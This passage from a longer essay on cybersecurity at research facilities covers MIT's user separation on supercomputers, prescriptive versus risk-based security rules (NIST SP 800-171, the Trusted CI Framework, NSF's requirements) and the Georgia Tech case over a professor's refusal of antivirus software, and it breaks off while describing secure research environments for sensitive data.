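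Scientists may tolerate monitoring only because they don't know about it. A scientist who unknowingly uses a monitored network has no reason to evade the monitoring, but that doesn't mean she has accepted it. She might object if she learned how much the logs reveal about whom she works with and when.

### How MIT hides users from each other

A monitor at the network border records little of what people on the same supercomputer can do to each other. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center deals with this. Nearly all its users write or modify programs, rarely with security in mind. The centre considered improving the code and training the people who write it, but new students arrive at universities every autumn, and nobody can rewrite every program that researchers use. It decided instead to change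 the machine so that one person's faulty program could do little harm to anyone else.

Suppose the astronomer shares this supercomputer with a student from a rival group. On an ordinary Linux system, each can list every program the other is running, along with the command that started it, which may include file names. A setting called hidepid restricts the list to the user's own programs. When a flaw in the job scheduler became public, hidepid was already protecting MIT's systems from it. Support staff who need to see everyone's programs can use a special tool.

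The scheduler's queue can reveal a scientist's username, the name of her job, its command and the directory she is working in. A scheduler setting hides other people's jobs and usage records. MIT also stopped placing different users' jobs on the same compute node, so if another user's program runs out of memory, it cannot crash hers. Users can open an SSH session on a node only while one of their jobs is running there. A scientist's own small jobs can still share a node, but some capacity sits idle because nobody else can use the spare processors on it.

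File sharing changed more visibly. The owner of a file can normally open it to everyone on the machine with one command, and may do so by accident. MIT altered Linux to prevent ordinary users from doing this. The astronomer can share files only through an approved project group, which the centre's staff create. A "data steward", usually the project's leader, approves each member.

If a scientist starts a network service such as a database on a compute node, other people's programs can usually try to connect to it, and many research programs don't check who is connecting. An ordinary firewall needs rules that state in advance which services to allow, so it may have no rule for a service she wrote that morning. MIT's user-based firewall instead checks who owns the connecting programs.

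1. The student's program tries to connect to the astronomer's database.
2. The receiving node holds the request and queries the sending node for the owner of the program.
3. It allows the connection if the same person owns both programs, or if the student belongs to a project group for which the astronomer has opened the service.
4. Once a connection is open, its data pass without further checks.

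The firewall also stops two users who pick the same port number from accidentally sending data into each other's programs. Users can open tools such as notebooks in a browser through the centre's web portal, which requires a login and applies the same rule.

Graphics processors, which speed up many calculations, do not record who owns the data in their memory, and they do not clear that memory between jobs. The student might therefore have been able to read what the astronomer's last job left behind. MIT now restricts each processor to the user the scheduler assigned it to, and clears its memory when the job ends.

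Some users package a program in a container, a file that also holds the other software the program needs. This requires administrator rights, so users have to build the container on their own computers and copy it to the supercomputer. The separation rules still apply to programs inside the container.

A few gaps remain. The student can still see the names of files in shared temporary directories, and some direct connections over the supercomputer's high-speed network bypass the user-based firewall.

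Most users would probably never notice that they can't see other people's programs. But the astronomer would notice the file-sharing rule when a collaborator needs her results and they have no project group. Prout and colleagues concede that some people may find the groups bureaucratic, and call these occasions "teaching opportunities".

### What nobody counted

Prout and colleagues say that the changes "greatly improved the security, usability, and reliability" of their systems, but they report no data from surveys, support tickets or complaints, and no search for workarounds. A user who finds project groups too slow might email the files or put them on a commercial cloud service, and the supercomputer's permissions would still look correct. The centre could learn a lot from the number of requests for groups, the time staff take to approve them, and interviews with people who stopped sharing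 files on the machine.

Sharma's figures from Berkeley Lab are also incomplete for this purpose, because they include the number of blocks but not the number of legitimate collaborators the laboratory blocked by mistake. The laboratory has built a system to manage the removal of some ten million blocks, which suggests that it does not expect every block to be permanent but does not show how many were mistakes.

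The evidence on the Science DMZ is better because it includes speeds before and after a change. A scientist at the Oak Ridge supercomputing centre had waited more than a working day to transfer one 33-gigabyte file between there and NERSC. After both centres installed data transfer nodes, researchers achieved 200 megabytes per second, at which the same file would take less than three minutes. That speed gives scientists a reason to keep using the system, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the restrictions on the node. Dart and colleagues also chose these cases to promote the design. Adoption by universities is weak evidence too, since an NSF programme that began in 2012 had paid for about 20 Science DMZs by the time Dart and colleagues wrote.

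Several of these sources also have an interest in the result. Berkeley Lab runs ESnet, which promotes the Science DMZ, and Zeek began at the lab. A former director of ESnet co-founded Corelight, the company behind Zeek (Berkeley Lab, 2023).

A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that security controls aren't slowing scientists down, because scientists often don't know how fast a transfer should be. Dart and colleagues describe a case at Pennsylvania State University in which a slowdown went unrecognised for a long time. Partners from Virginia Tech kept equipment there behind a firewall, and noticed that their transfers ran at about 50 Mbit/s on connections of 1 Gbit/s. Engineers found that a security setting on the firewall was altering packets, which limited how much data the sender could have in transit. When they turned the setting off, incoming transfers became nearly 5 times faster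 and outgoing ones close to 12 times. Many other people in the College of Engineering had also been affected without knowing it.

Some protections unavoidably slow computers enough for users to notice. Prout and colleagues cite their earlier measurements, in which the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, reduced performance by 15 to 40 per cent. Some industries refused to accept the slowdown, and Linux gained an option to run without the fixes. This refusal is stronger evidence of how people react to a control than anything published about MIT's user separation.

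### An authorised user with a file to copy

MIT's separation protects the astronomer from the student. It also limits the damage if an intruder steals the astronomer's SSH key, because he can read only the files she can read. This protection fails if he gains full administrator control, as the intruder did on several machines at the San Diego Supercomputer Center in 2004, because an administrator can turn off the restrictions.

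None of this protection restrains the astronomer herself. She can read every file her project group shares with her and copy it to her laptop. A Science DMZ, which is built to move large amounts of data off campus, would help her do this quickly. At 10 Gbit/s, a terabyte transfers in 13 minutes. An access list can limit which outside computers connect, but it cannot distinguish an approved transfer to a partner university from an improper one to the same address. *The medical science DMZ* proposes the design for health data and claims that it can preserve privacy and meet regulations, but a researcher with permission to read patients' records could still misuse them.

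Zeek would record the size, time and destination of her transfer, but at a laboratory where people send terabytes every day, the transfer may look like ordinary work. She could also control the computers at both ends. Paxson deliberately left that situation out of Bro's design because two cooperating computers can hide a message in ways that are extremely hard to detect. To stop her, a facility would have to restrict copying itself, and she would notice the restriction the first time she tried to take her own results home.

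## Should research facilities follow a fixed list of controls or judge their own risks?

A limit on copying makes sense for patients' records, but much less for telescope images that will be public next year. Somebody has to decide which systems should have one. With prescriptive security, a government or funder lists the controls in advance and requires them of everyone the rule covers. With risk-based security, each project works out what could harm it and chooses controls to match. US agencies use both approaches. The Department of Defense writes a fixed list into contracts that involve sensitive information, while NSF lets the operators of its telescopes and research ships design their own security programmes.

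### What the fixed list requires

The list is NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-171. It covers controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified information that law or government policy requires people to protect, such as some technical data from defence research. The current version, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), is for universities, companies and other organisations outside the federal government. It applies only to the parts of a system that handle this information or protect the parts that do, so a university can keep the information on a separate system and leave its other computers out. NIST only recommends the requirements, and agencies make them binding by putting them in contracts.

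Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3* counts 97 requirements in 17 families, such as access control and incident response. The previous version of the standard had 110, but the new one takes no less work to follow. ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents, calculates that the 97 requirements contain 297 separate demands. The company also says that defence contracts still use the older version.

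Three of the requirements suit an office much better than a supercomputer.

- Computers may run only approved software, but the imagined astronomer creates a new program every time she compiles a change. Staff could approve everything her compiler produces, but then the rule would stop very little.
- The network must refuse all traffic that nobody has specifically allowed. This works for a data transfer node with a few known partners, but not for a network service that a scientist wrote that morning.
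- Ordinary users need MFA, as administrators do. People can manage this, but the program that submits jobs for the ATLAS and CMS experiments has no phone.

Defence contractors can propose an equally effective alternative to a listed control, but the department has to approve it first. A centre that wanted to use something like KIT's command keys, each of which can run only one approved command, might therefore have to persuade an official with no experience of running a supercomputer.

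The list is also meant only to protect confidentiality. For example, it requires organisations to keep their backups confidential but does not require them to make any. An observatory could meet every requirement and still lose a year of images when a disk fails. Welch argued in EDUCAUSE Review that the list is not necessarily the best fit for every part of a university, because open science depends mainly on integrity and availability.

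Governments still have good reasons to like a common list. An agency that funds thousands of organisations can't study each one's instruments and data. With a list, an official can check a laboratory without understanding its science and compare it with others. The government can also enforce a contract that names specific controls, as when the Justice Department sued Georgia Tech. ComplianceForge counts 510 points for an assessor to check in the list's current version, up from 320. The National Institutes of Health has extended the list to some human genetic data.

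Universities benefit from common rules too. Adams and colleagues found that campus security offices tend to understand compliance-based security, so a project that holds medical records can probably use existing campus policies and systems, while a project with an unusual telescope is less likely to find suitable ones.

### A framework that prescribes who decides

According to Welch, Trusted CI developed its Framework in response to NIST SP 800-171. The Framework was meant to give universities a programme for open science that an auditor would recognise as a security programme. It has four "pillars", which contain 16 requirements called "musts".

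| Pillar | What an organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Fit security to its mission; identify the people and obligations involved; document its information and systems; classify them by importance |
| Governance | Involve its leaders; settle who may accept a risk; appoint a security lead; cover everyone with access; maintain policies; evaluate and improve the programme |
| Resources | Provide enough resources; keep a security budget; assign staff; identify outside help |
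| Controls | Adopt a baseline set of controls; add or substitute others where warranted |

Only the last two of the 16 musts deal directly with controls. Must 15 requires an organisation to adopt a baseline control set, a ready-made list of default controls. The organisation can choose the list unless the law imposes one on its data. Must 16 allows it to replace a baseline control with an alternative that reduces the risk and does more for its mission. KIT's command keys would be a reasonable example of such an alternative.

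In February 2026, Trusted CI's staff spent a week with engineers at SPHERE, an NSF-funded facility for cybersecurity experiments, comparing the facility's existing practices with the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list. SPHERE adopted the list as its baseline and used the gaps to plan improvements. Trusted CI is also revising its advice on baselines, and released a draft chapter, *Must 15 (Baseline Control Set)*, in October 2025.

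Trusted CI concentrates on leadership and money because it thinks these are the areas where security programmes usually fail. In Pacific Wave's *Get Your Cybersecurity Program Up and Running with the Trusted CI Framework* (2023), Scott Russell of Indiana University says the main obstacles are a lack of money, governance and leaders' involvement, and a poor fit with the mission. Many organisations have no security budget, or have one buried in the IT budget.

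An outside reviewer can check most of the musts, such as whether a facility has a budget and a security lead, but learns less about how safe the machines are. A facility's leaders could follow the whole procedure and still be wrong to formally accept a serious risk. NIST SP 800-171 leaves them much less room to make that mistake.

### A telescope archive, from asset to control

The Framework requires an organisation to know what it most needs to protect, which can be hard for a scientist who has never thought about attackers. *Open Science Cyber Risk Profile* (Peisert, Welch and colleagues, 2022) provides a method for working this out that uses four terms.

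- An asset is something the project needs, such as data, an instrument or its reputation.
- A concern is a harmful change to an asset, whatever causes it.
- A consequence is the effect of that change on the project's work.
- An avenue of attack is a way in which the change could come about.

Their worked example is a small project that uses two telescopes to track changes in the night sky. The scientists first identify everyone with a stake in the project, including the institutions that house the telescopes. They then list their assets and look up each one in a catalogue of diagrams that link typical concerns to consequences and avenues of attack. For unpublished data, they rank loss as the worst outcome, corruption as a close second and early exposure as the least serious. Early exposure would still take away their control over how they announce a discovery. Finally, they follow the diagram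 from the data to the servers that hold it, and then to the ways an intruder could reach those servers.

Scientists and IT staff are then supposed to agree on controls, but Peisert and colleagues leave that choice outside the profile. The last column of the table below therefore goes beyond their work by showing controls a team might choose for an archive of this kind.

| Concern | Consequence | Avenue of attack | Possible control |
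|---|---|---|---|
| Lost images | Nobody can repeat the observations | Ransomware on a team member's laptop | Off-site copies that the laptop cannot change |
| Altered brightness values | The team publishes a false result | An intruder with a stolen SSH key | MFA for people who can change files, and checksums on a separate machine |
| Early exposure | A rival announces the discovery first | A former guest's account | Guest accounts that expire |

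A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the code. The team can recalculate it later to see whether an image has changed since the telescope took it.

The ransomware row resembles a real case that Peisert and colleagues describe. A laboratory member opened a fake invoice on a laptop at home, then took the laptop to work and connected it to the group's shared drive. Everyone in the group could change every file on the drive, so the ransomware could encrypt all of them. The laboratory restored the drive from a backup but lost everything added or changed since that backup.

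This method may persuade a scientist who thinks nobody would attack her, because she can worry about damage to her data whatever its cause. Peisert and colleagues include a case in which a cosmic ray flips a single bit in a scientific dataset. A checksum could reveal that damage as well as an attacker's changes, so she may want one even if she doesn't expect hackers. LeDuc, Peisert and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Open Science Cyber Risk Profile* that they started from scientific assets because attackers' methods change. They also wanted scientists and security staff to have a common way to discuss risk.

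The team in the example cares least about exposure, which is what NIST SP 800-171 aims to prevent.

The profile's main weakness is that it leaves out likelihood. The team can use it to identify which loss would hurt most, but not to decide whether to spend the next $5,000 on backups or MFA. Peisert and colleagues report that the University of Western Australia's Zadko telescope came under attack in 2017 as two neutron stars merged, so such a loss is possible. But one case is not enough to calculate how much a similar telescope should spend to prevent it.

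### Why JASON advised NSF against prescription

In fiscal year 2021, NSF commissioned JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, to review cybersecurity at NSF's major facilities. The agency asked how the facilities could keep supplying good data to researchers while reducing the threat of attacks. JASON's report contained 13 findings and seven recommendations. NSF agreed with all seven recommendations and published its responses in *JASON Report on Facilities Cybersecurity*.

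| JASON's recommendation | NSF's response |
|---|---|
| Keep helping facilities to assess their own risks, and avoid prescription | Continue to oversee plans tailored to each facility |
| Create an executive post for cybersecurity strategy | Create it within six months |
| Use annual reports and reviews to check for current best practice | Make cybersecurity a required part of annual reports |
| Prepare a procedure for major incidents | Have a working group develop a fuller response plan |
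| Provide enough money, in proportion to the risk | Develop a list of risks with each facility, then combine the lists to find the highest |
| Plan security into new facilities from the start | Make it a criterion in competitions to run a facility |
| Stay aware of national security concerns | Assess those concerns |

JASON argued against a fixed list of controls because it thought one list would suit such varied facilities poorly, waste resources and fall behind changing threats. The research ships in Trusted CI's interviews illustrate the first two problems, because money spent on sending security logs over a slow satellite link could not be spent on something more useful.

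NIST's schedule supports the third reason. NIST last updated the previous version of SP 800-171 in January 2021 and replaced it in May 2024, and defence contracts have not yet adopted the new version. This matters less for basic measures such as backups and prompt updates, which were already good advice at the time of the 2004 attacks and still are.

These arguments rest on experience and design. NSF's summary includes no figures showing that facilities with more freedom suffer fewer attacks. Most of JASON's other recommendations would add planning or supervision, so it was not proposing to leave facilities alone. It wanted each facility to decide how to manage its security, and NSF to judge whether the facility does so competently.

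### What NSF requires in 2026

NSF's contract terms follow that division. Its *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) apply to major facilities' new agreements and funding amendments from 31 July 2026. They make the operator responsible for the security of every computer system it uses for the award. Within 90 days of the start, the operator must send NSF a written summary of its security programme, including its risk assessment, safeguards and training. It must also explain how it will measure success. The information security term does not list required controls, and NSF treats the summary as "the basis of a dialogue".

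NSF is much stricter about reporting. An operator must notify it within 24 hours of an incident that disrupts operations for more than an hour, exposes personal data or affects an international partner, among other cases. If the incident stops NSF-supported research, a full report is due within seven days of its discovery. The 24-hour rule also covers any "significant or persistent attempt" to break in. Strangers probe networks like Berkeley Lab's so often that a facility would need to agree with NSF on what counts as significant.

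NSF combines discretion for research facilities with a short common list of controls. The final draft of its *Research Infrastructure Guide* (2025) renamed the cybersecurity section "Information Assurance" and included guidance on a management plan for both major and mid-scale facilities. A section of the guide becomes binding when the award terms or notice refer to it. By February 2026, the guide also had 14 critical controls, which SPHERE was using alongside the baseline it had chosen.

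NSF has also considered asking facilities for more information that it could compare between them. *Cybersecurity for USG Research* (Carpenter and Avallone) listed a named security standard, a detailed risk register and a separate budget line for security as possible requirements. The 2026 information security term requires a risk assessment, but not a named standard or a separate budget.

In March 2025, some of the people who would have to carry out the guide's requirements commented on the draft section, including staff from the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (Research Infrastructure Security Community, *Comments on Section 5.3 of the 2025 Draft*, 2025). Because the commenters were technology and security staff, they were more likely to catch a rule that would break an instrument than one that would only irritate astronomers.

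Rules under the presidential memorandum NSPM-33 could reduce this flexibility. They will require institutions that receive at least $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a research security programme that includes cybersecurity. The White House published guidelines in July 2024, but COGR, an association of research universities, still listed the cybersecurity standards as pending at the end of September 2025, and EDUCAUSE described the rules as unfinished in 2026. If the final standards resemble NIST SP 800-171, open research could have to follow a list of controls written for confidential information. If they resemble the Trusted CI Framework, universities would mostly have to change their planning and paperwork.

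JASON has since advised NSF on the wider problem of foreign interference in research. Research Professional News' *National Science Foundation told it should assess research risks on project-by-project basis* reported that JASON again preferred judging projects individually, but warned that university researchers were less aware of security than they should be. Their lack of awareness casts some doubt on how well they would judge their own risks.

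### Projects that used their freedom badly

Trusted CI favours flexibility, so its accounts of projects that failed to protect themselves are useful evidence against its own position. By 2019 it had worked directly with 41 NSF projects, including nine of the largest facilities. Adams and colleagues list warning signs that its work with a project will have little lasting effect. The project's managers may not commit to a plan, or the project may be too busy with an upcoming release. Some projects also lack basic security measures. Trusted CI now either tells them to adopt these measures before it helps with anything else or makes adopting them the first goal of the work.

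For those basic measures, Adams and colleagues recommend an existing list of controls to nearly any project with ordinary IT. Peisert and colleagues are even firmer, telling projects that haven't taken steps such as backups, updates and changing default passwords to stop and do so before using the risk profile. This amounts to advice to follow a short list first and exercise judgement afterwards. They estimate that such steps provide about 80 per cent of good security, but they give no data for the figure, so it is best read as experienced practitioners' sense of priorities.

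Judging risks also takes time and expertise, which small projects usually lack. Adams and colleagues write that even the largest NSF facilities struggle to develop a tailored approach. A graduate student who maintains a program in her spare time could probably follow ten clear instructions, but she would have trouble identifying what she needs to protect, estimating threats and defending her choices to a reviewer.

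Another problem is that a project that sets its own security budget can set it at zero. According to Adams and colleagues, a study of US Department of Energy laboratories put security spending at about 0.5 per cent of the total budget and about 10 per cent of the IT budget. If a full-time specialist costs $150,000 a year, a facility spending at those rates would need a total budget of $30 million, including $1.5 million for IT, to afford one.

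The Energy Department figures come from a 2016 talk and show what laboratories spent on security rather than what they needed. JASON advised NSF to base security budgets on the risk of an attack, which may have little to do with a facility's cost. An inexpensive archive with the only copy of some observations could deserve more protection than an expensive instrument whose data are already stored in three places. The percentages are most useful for raising the issue with a project that spends nothing on security.

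A fixed list wouldn't solve all of these problems. A project with no security staff would probably fail an inspection under NIST SP 800-171 too. But the failure would be visible, and the project's security lead, if there was one, could use it to ask managers for money. Under a risk-based approach, those managers can record that they accept the risk and leave the problem unfixed.

Projects that judge their own risks also need to learn from each other's mistakes, but Adams and colleagues found that many are reluctant to discuss their incidents, often out of embarrassment. A scientist who doesn't hear about attacks on projects like hers may wrongly conclude that such attacks are rare. NSF's strict rules on notification could help to correct this if the agency shares what it learns.

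### Has anyone compared the results?

No study appears to compare how similar research facilities fare under the two approaches. Adams and colleagues cite none, and neither does NSF in its responses to JASON. Trusted CI asks projects to rate its help and follows up later, but Adams and colleagues admit that they "continue to wrestle" with how to measure its effect. Facilities that adopt the Framework in groups spend six months on it and finish with an assessment of their programme and a plan. An inspection under NIST SP 800-171 establishes which controls an organisation has. Neither the assessment nor the inspection shows how many intrusions or lost days of research the effort prevented.

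Comparing incident counts would not settle which approach works better either. Systems that hold defence information attract different attackers from those that hold astronomy images. A facility with better monitoring will also detect more intrusions, so it could look less secure than one that misses them.

NSPM-33 may create a fairer test. Once its cybersecurity standards take effect, universities just above the $50 million threshold will have to follow them and universities just below will not. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so researchers could compare them before and after the change. They should hire outside testers to attempt break-ins rather than rely on incidents the universities report, count lost research time, and interview scientists about workarounds. There may be too few universities near the threshold for a clear answer, but even a rough one would improve on the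 present evidence.

Until someone runs such a test, the choice can reasonably depend on who suffers when a project misjudges its risks. If the astronomer's team underestimates the risk to its images, it mostly harms its own work, and it knows the value of those images better than any official. A university that mishandles the government's information harms people who had no part in the decision, which is a good argument for a fixed list even if the list obstructs some research. Login security should be a fixed requirement for the same reason. In 2004 and 2020, intruders used passwords and keys stolen at one centre to break into others, so a centre that accepted weak logins also put other centres at risk.

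## What does the Georgia Tech case show about refusing a required control?

The Department of Defense can require NIST SP 800-171 in a contract, but the university has to make its scientists follow it. According to the US government, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) refused to use antivirus software, one of the standard's controls, for about two years, and the university let him.

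The Georgia Tech Research Corporation (GTRC), which signs the university's research contracts, settled the case without admitting anything, and no court ruled on the facts. The government's account of events before the settlement is therefore allegation, although the government quotes emails and sworn testimony for much of it.

### Two defence contracts and a "nonstarter"

The Astrolavos Lab, directed by Manos Antonakakis, studies cyberattacks and how to identify the people behind them. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) concerns two of the lab's contracts. The first, with the Air Force, ran from late 2016 to the end of 2021, and GTRC billed $21.9 million for it. The second began in October 2022, and GTRC had billed $9.3 million by April 2024. The government alleges that both contracts required the lab to follow NIST SP 800-171.

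In 2019 Kyle Smith, a member of the university's compliance team, began writing the lab's first security plan and suggested antivirus software. On 22 November the professor replied by email: "Endpoint [antivirus] agent is a nonstarter." An endpoint agent is a program that runs on each computer, monitors it for threats and usually reports to a central office.

The university's policy allowed a substitute only where antivirus software was too difficult or impractical to install. The lab's head of IT told investigators that only the professor's opposition prevented installation. According to Smith, pressure from "executive leadership" led his team to accept measures such as the campus firewall as a substitute anyway. Smith disagreed with the decision.

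The firewall was a poor substitute because its antivirus feature was switched off until December 2021. The head of IT testified that he had believed it was on. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza worked on the university's security team and later became the whistleblowers in the case. In *Complaint* (2022), they allege that most of the machines in the plan were not behind a firewall when the lab signed the plan. They also say the plan listed a disk encryption program as protection against malware, which disk encryption cannot provide.

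The plan took effect in February 2020, more than three years after work on the first contract began. It covered the lab's servers and the professor's laptop but left out most of the other laptops and desktops, even though people used them to connect to those servers.

In December 2020, Georgia Tech reported a security score to the Department of Defense, which had just begun requiring one before awarding such contracts. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. Georgia Tech reported 98 for its whole campus. The government alleges that this score was false because the campus had no single computer system to assess. Staff had scored a model of a laboratory that used all the university's standard solutions, and the head of the compliance team described it in testimony as a "fictitious environment". Rebecca Caravati, then GTRC's general manager,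 said she had warned colleagues that the score could mislead the government.

Even an accurate score would have revealed little about the refusal. The three requirements that the government links most directly to antivirus software are together worth 13 points, so a lab that refused the software but met every other requirement could have reported 97 out of 110.

### Billing stopped, and the software went in

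In November 2021 the lab asked Koza to open one of its servers to the internet. He noticed that the server had no malware protection and asked the lab to install it first. The lab's system administrator replied that the professor would not approve it and that the security plan exempted the lab. Koza's colleagues on the compliance team told him there was no such exemption. The plan did state that the lab was not using endpoint protection.

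Koza kept the server closed for several weeks, but the lab still did not install the software. He then told Caravati, whose office froze billing on the Air Force contract at the start of December. She wrote that an invoice sent during a known violation "could be considered a false claim". The lab installed antivirus software that month, the last of the five-year contract, and on 9 December the university's chief information security officer wrote that three days of work had corrected the problem.

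The freeze is the case's best evidence of what could change the professor's decision. A delay to his research had not been enough, but a threat to his funding made him comply within days. There is no evidence that he came to accept the control, however. He may also have found it easier to give way because the contract was nearly over.

Craig and Koza allege that the university resumed billing while other violations remained. They say the chief information security officer told staff to stop looking for problems and to stop reporting them to the contracting office. Koza wrote in an internal ethics report that this officer did not want to be "in the business of stopping research". Craig received a poor performance review, and Koza resigned in June 2022. Both call this retaliation, but no court has examined the claim.

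### How a missing control became a fraud case

Craig and Koza sued in July 2022 under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly bills the US government falsely. A defendant who loses must pay three times the government's losses and a penalty for each false claim. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

Each of GTRC's invoices certified that the charges complied with the contract. The government argued that these certifications were false because the lab lacked controls that the contract required. Under this theory, the government didn't have to show that anyone had stolen data, and it didn't allege that the missing controls had led to any theft.

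The government joined the suit in February 2024 and filed its own complaint that August. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, this was the first case litigated under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which the department had started in 2021.

Georgia Tech's main defence was that the lab did fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists are free to publish. A spokesperson told The Record that the government had said the work needed no cybersecurity restrictions and had publicised the findings (*DOJ joins suit against Georgia Tech over cybersecurity failures with Defense Department*). In October 2024 the university asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the rules did not apply to its research contracts (Wilson, 2024, *Ga. Tech Says No Basis For Feds' Cybersecurity FCA Suit*). It also argued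 that the government had not adequately shown that the claims for payment were false, that the university knew they were false, or that the rules mattered to the government's decision to pay.

The defence has some support, because the government acknowledged in its complaint that the second contract originally covered only fundamental research, although the parties amended it a month later to add restricted work. The defence looks weaker for the first contract, which banned the release of any information without approval. The professor had marked some of his slides as restricted, and a student in the lab told the head of IT that he had a large amount of controlled data on various servers. Georgia Tech would also have had to overcome a broader federal rule that the government relied on, which requires malware protection for any contract information not meant for the public.

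The parties settled after mediation, before the judge decided the question, and signed the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* on 29 September 2025. GTRC agreed to pay $875,000, half of it as restitution, but "strictly denies" the allegations. Craig and Koza received $201,250 of that money.

The settlement is small compared with what the government might have won. The government had paid $19.5 million on the two contracts since May 2019, when the alleged violations began, and argued that the work it received was of "diminished or no value". If a court had counted the full $19.5 million as a loss, triple damages would have been about $58.6 million. The restitution is about 2 per cent of the $19.5 million. Neither side has explained the figure. The government may have doubted its case, or it may only have thought that its actual losses were small.

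### Why an expert might refuse antivirus software

The court papers contain no technical reason from the professor, and he did not respond to The Record. The closest is an email in which the lab's administrator told Koza that "this" would directly affect the lab's ability to do research. The administrator may have meant the antivirus software or Koza's refusal to open the server.

A security researcher could have had sound objections. Antivirus software removes or isolates files that look malicious, and a lab that studies attacks may need to keep them. An endpoint agent has extensive control over the computer it protects, so a flaw in the agent can let an attacker in. If the agent reports to a central office, more people can learn what is on the machine. Craig and Koza mention that the lab received "malware trace data" from outside organisations, which makes the first objection plausible,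 but nobody has reported that the professor raised it.

He was careful about secrecy in other ways. In emails he sent the day he refused, he wrote that he could share his restricted slides only with the officials in charge of the contract, and that he did not even send the slides by email. He may have trusted his own judgement about what protected the data more than a standard list. If so, he was objecting to the control itself, the least common of the four causes in the surveys and interviews of scientists.

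These objections would justify an exception for some machines, but hardly for the whole lab. The lab could keep computers for studying malware apart from the others, and a laptop that holds slides for a defence agency does not need to store malicious files. The university could also have asked the Department of Defense to approve an alternative. The government alleges that it never did, which would mean the owners of the information had no say in the risk.

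### Where the professor's bargaining power came from

Former employees told investigators that researchers who brought in large contracts were like "star quarterbacks", and that senior leaders gave in to them because of the money. The complaint does not name every employee it quotes on this point, and some may have had grievances, but the university's finances make the account believable.

GTRC gives Georgia Tech the money for each contract's direct costs and 78.3 per cent of the overhead, the share of the price that pays for general expenses, and keeps the rest. Both organisations therefore lose income if a professor gives up a contract or takes it to another university. Managers can see that loss, but they can't see the attacks that antivirus software prevents.

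The professor was the principal investigator, so the contract depended on him more than on anyone in the security office. The lab's system administrators worked for him, not for the central IT department. According to Craig and Koza, the compliance team often had to take these administrators' word for what was installed. The team was expected both to make each lab compliant and to judge whether it was, which gave it a reason to accept whatever the lab already had.

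Staff in a weak security office can learn to give in before anyone overrules them. One former employee described a culture in which staff assumed that "somebody up the line is going to overturn me" and felt they might as well ignore the policy. Smith could object to the professor's refusal but had no authority to stop the contract. Caravati had that authority, and her office had a reason to use it because it would be sending the false invoices.

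The professor bore few of the publicly known consequences. He was not a defendant, although the settlement does not rule out individual liability. GTRC paid the $875,000 and cannot charge its legal costs to federal contracts. Craig and Koza say their careers suffered, though they received money from the settlement. For years, the Department of Defense bore a risk it had not agreed to.

### Penn State and the cases under seal

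Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in October 2024 to settle similar allegations, also without admitting liability. The government alleged that the university had failed to implement certain controls from NIST SP 800-171 between January 2018 and November 2023, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). The whistleblower was the chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory.

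No individual scientist is known to have refused a control at Penn State. The failures there could have come from a lack of money, staff or attention, so Penn State's larger payment is not evidence of stronger resistance. Neither settlement required security improvements.

Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) counted the Georgia Tech agreement as the 14th settlement under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, but most of the defendants were not universities accused of giving in to a professor. Julie Bracker, the lawyer for the whistleblowers at both universities, told Report on Research Compliance that her firm had more than a dozen similar cases under seal, meaning the court was keeping them secret. She earns her living from such cases, and she did not say how many involved a scientist's refusal.

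Public cases are a poor guide to how often scientists refuse controls. A refusal reaches court only if somebody inside the university finds it, has evidence and is willing to risk a career by suing. Refusing a control that protects astronomy images would not usually lead to such a suit, because no defence contract requires the control. Georgia Tech's former chief information security officer testified that nearly every lab's plan differed from the university's model plan in at least one way, but many of these differences may have been sensible adjustments for unusual equipment.

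A university could measure this from its own records by listing each exception, who asked for it and the reason given, who approved it, and how much contract income the requester brought in. If scientists with large contracts got exceptions more often than colleagues who gave similar reasons, the "star quarterback" account would have support beyond one lab. Someone should also test whether each substitute works, since nobody at Georgia Tech seems to have checked that the firewall's antivirus feature was on for almost two years.

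## Will scientists work where they cannot copy the data out?

The professor at Georgia Tech could refuse a control because the university wanted the contracts he brought in. A scientist who needs other people's medical records has less bargaining power, because whoever holds the records can decide how she uses them. Many holders now require approved scientists to work in a secure research environment, a computing system where they can analyse sensitive data but cannot freely copy it out. British organisations often call it a trusted research environment.

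Scientists use these systems in large numbers. More than 20,000 researchers used the platform run by UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, before the platform closed in April 2026. But nobody had been checking the files they took out, so the platform's popularity is weak evidence that scientists would accept a system that strictly controls copying.

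### From application to published result

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, published a detailed design for such environments. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) explains the controls and the reasons for them. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to use hospital records to find out whether shift workers develop diabetes earlier than other people. Her project would go through six steps.

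1. She and a representative of the hospital describe the data, the planned analysis and the results they expect. Each separately answers a set of questions about how sensitive the work is, and so does an independent referee. Analysis starts only when they agree.
2. Staff run a script that creates a new set of virtual machines and storage for this project alone. The hospital uploads the records and then loses its access to that storage.
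3. After training, the epidemiologist logs in to a remote desktop with two-factor authentication. Her computer displays the screen of a machine in the data centre, where the records stay.
4. The machines inside the environment have no internet connection, so neither she nor a malicious program can send the records elsewhere.
5. She installs common software from a copy of the public libraries kept inside the environment. To bring in her own code, she uploads it to a holding area and loses access to it while someone reviews it. It then appears inside as read-only files.
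6. She puts her tables and charts in an output folder, along with the script that produced them. The hospital's representative and the referee check that they are safe to release.

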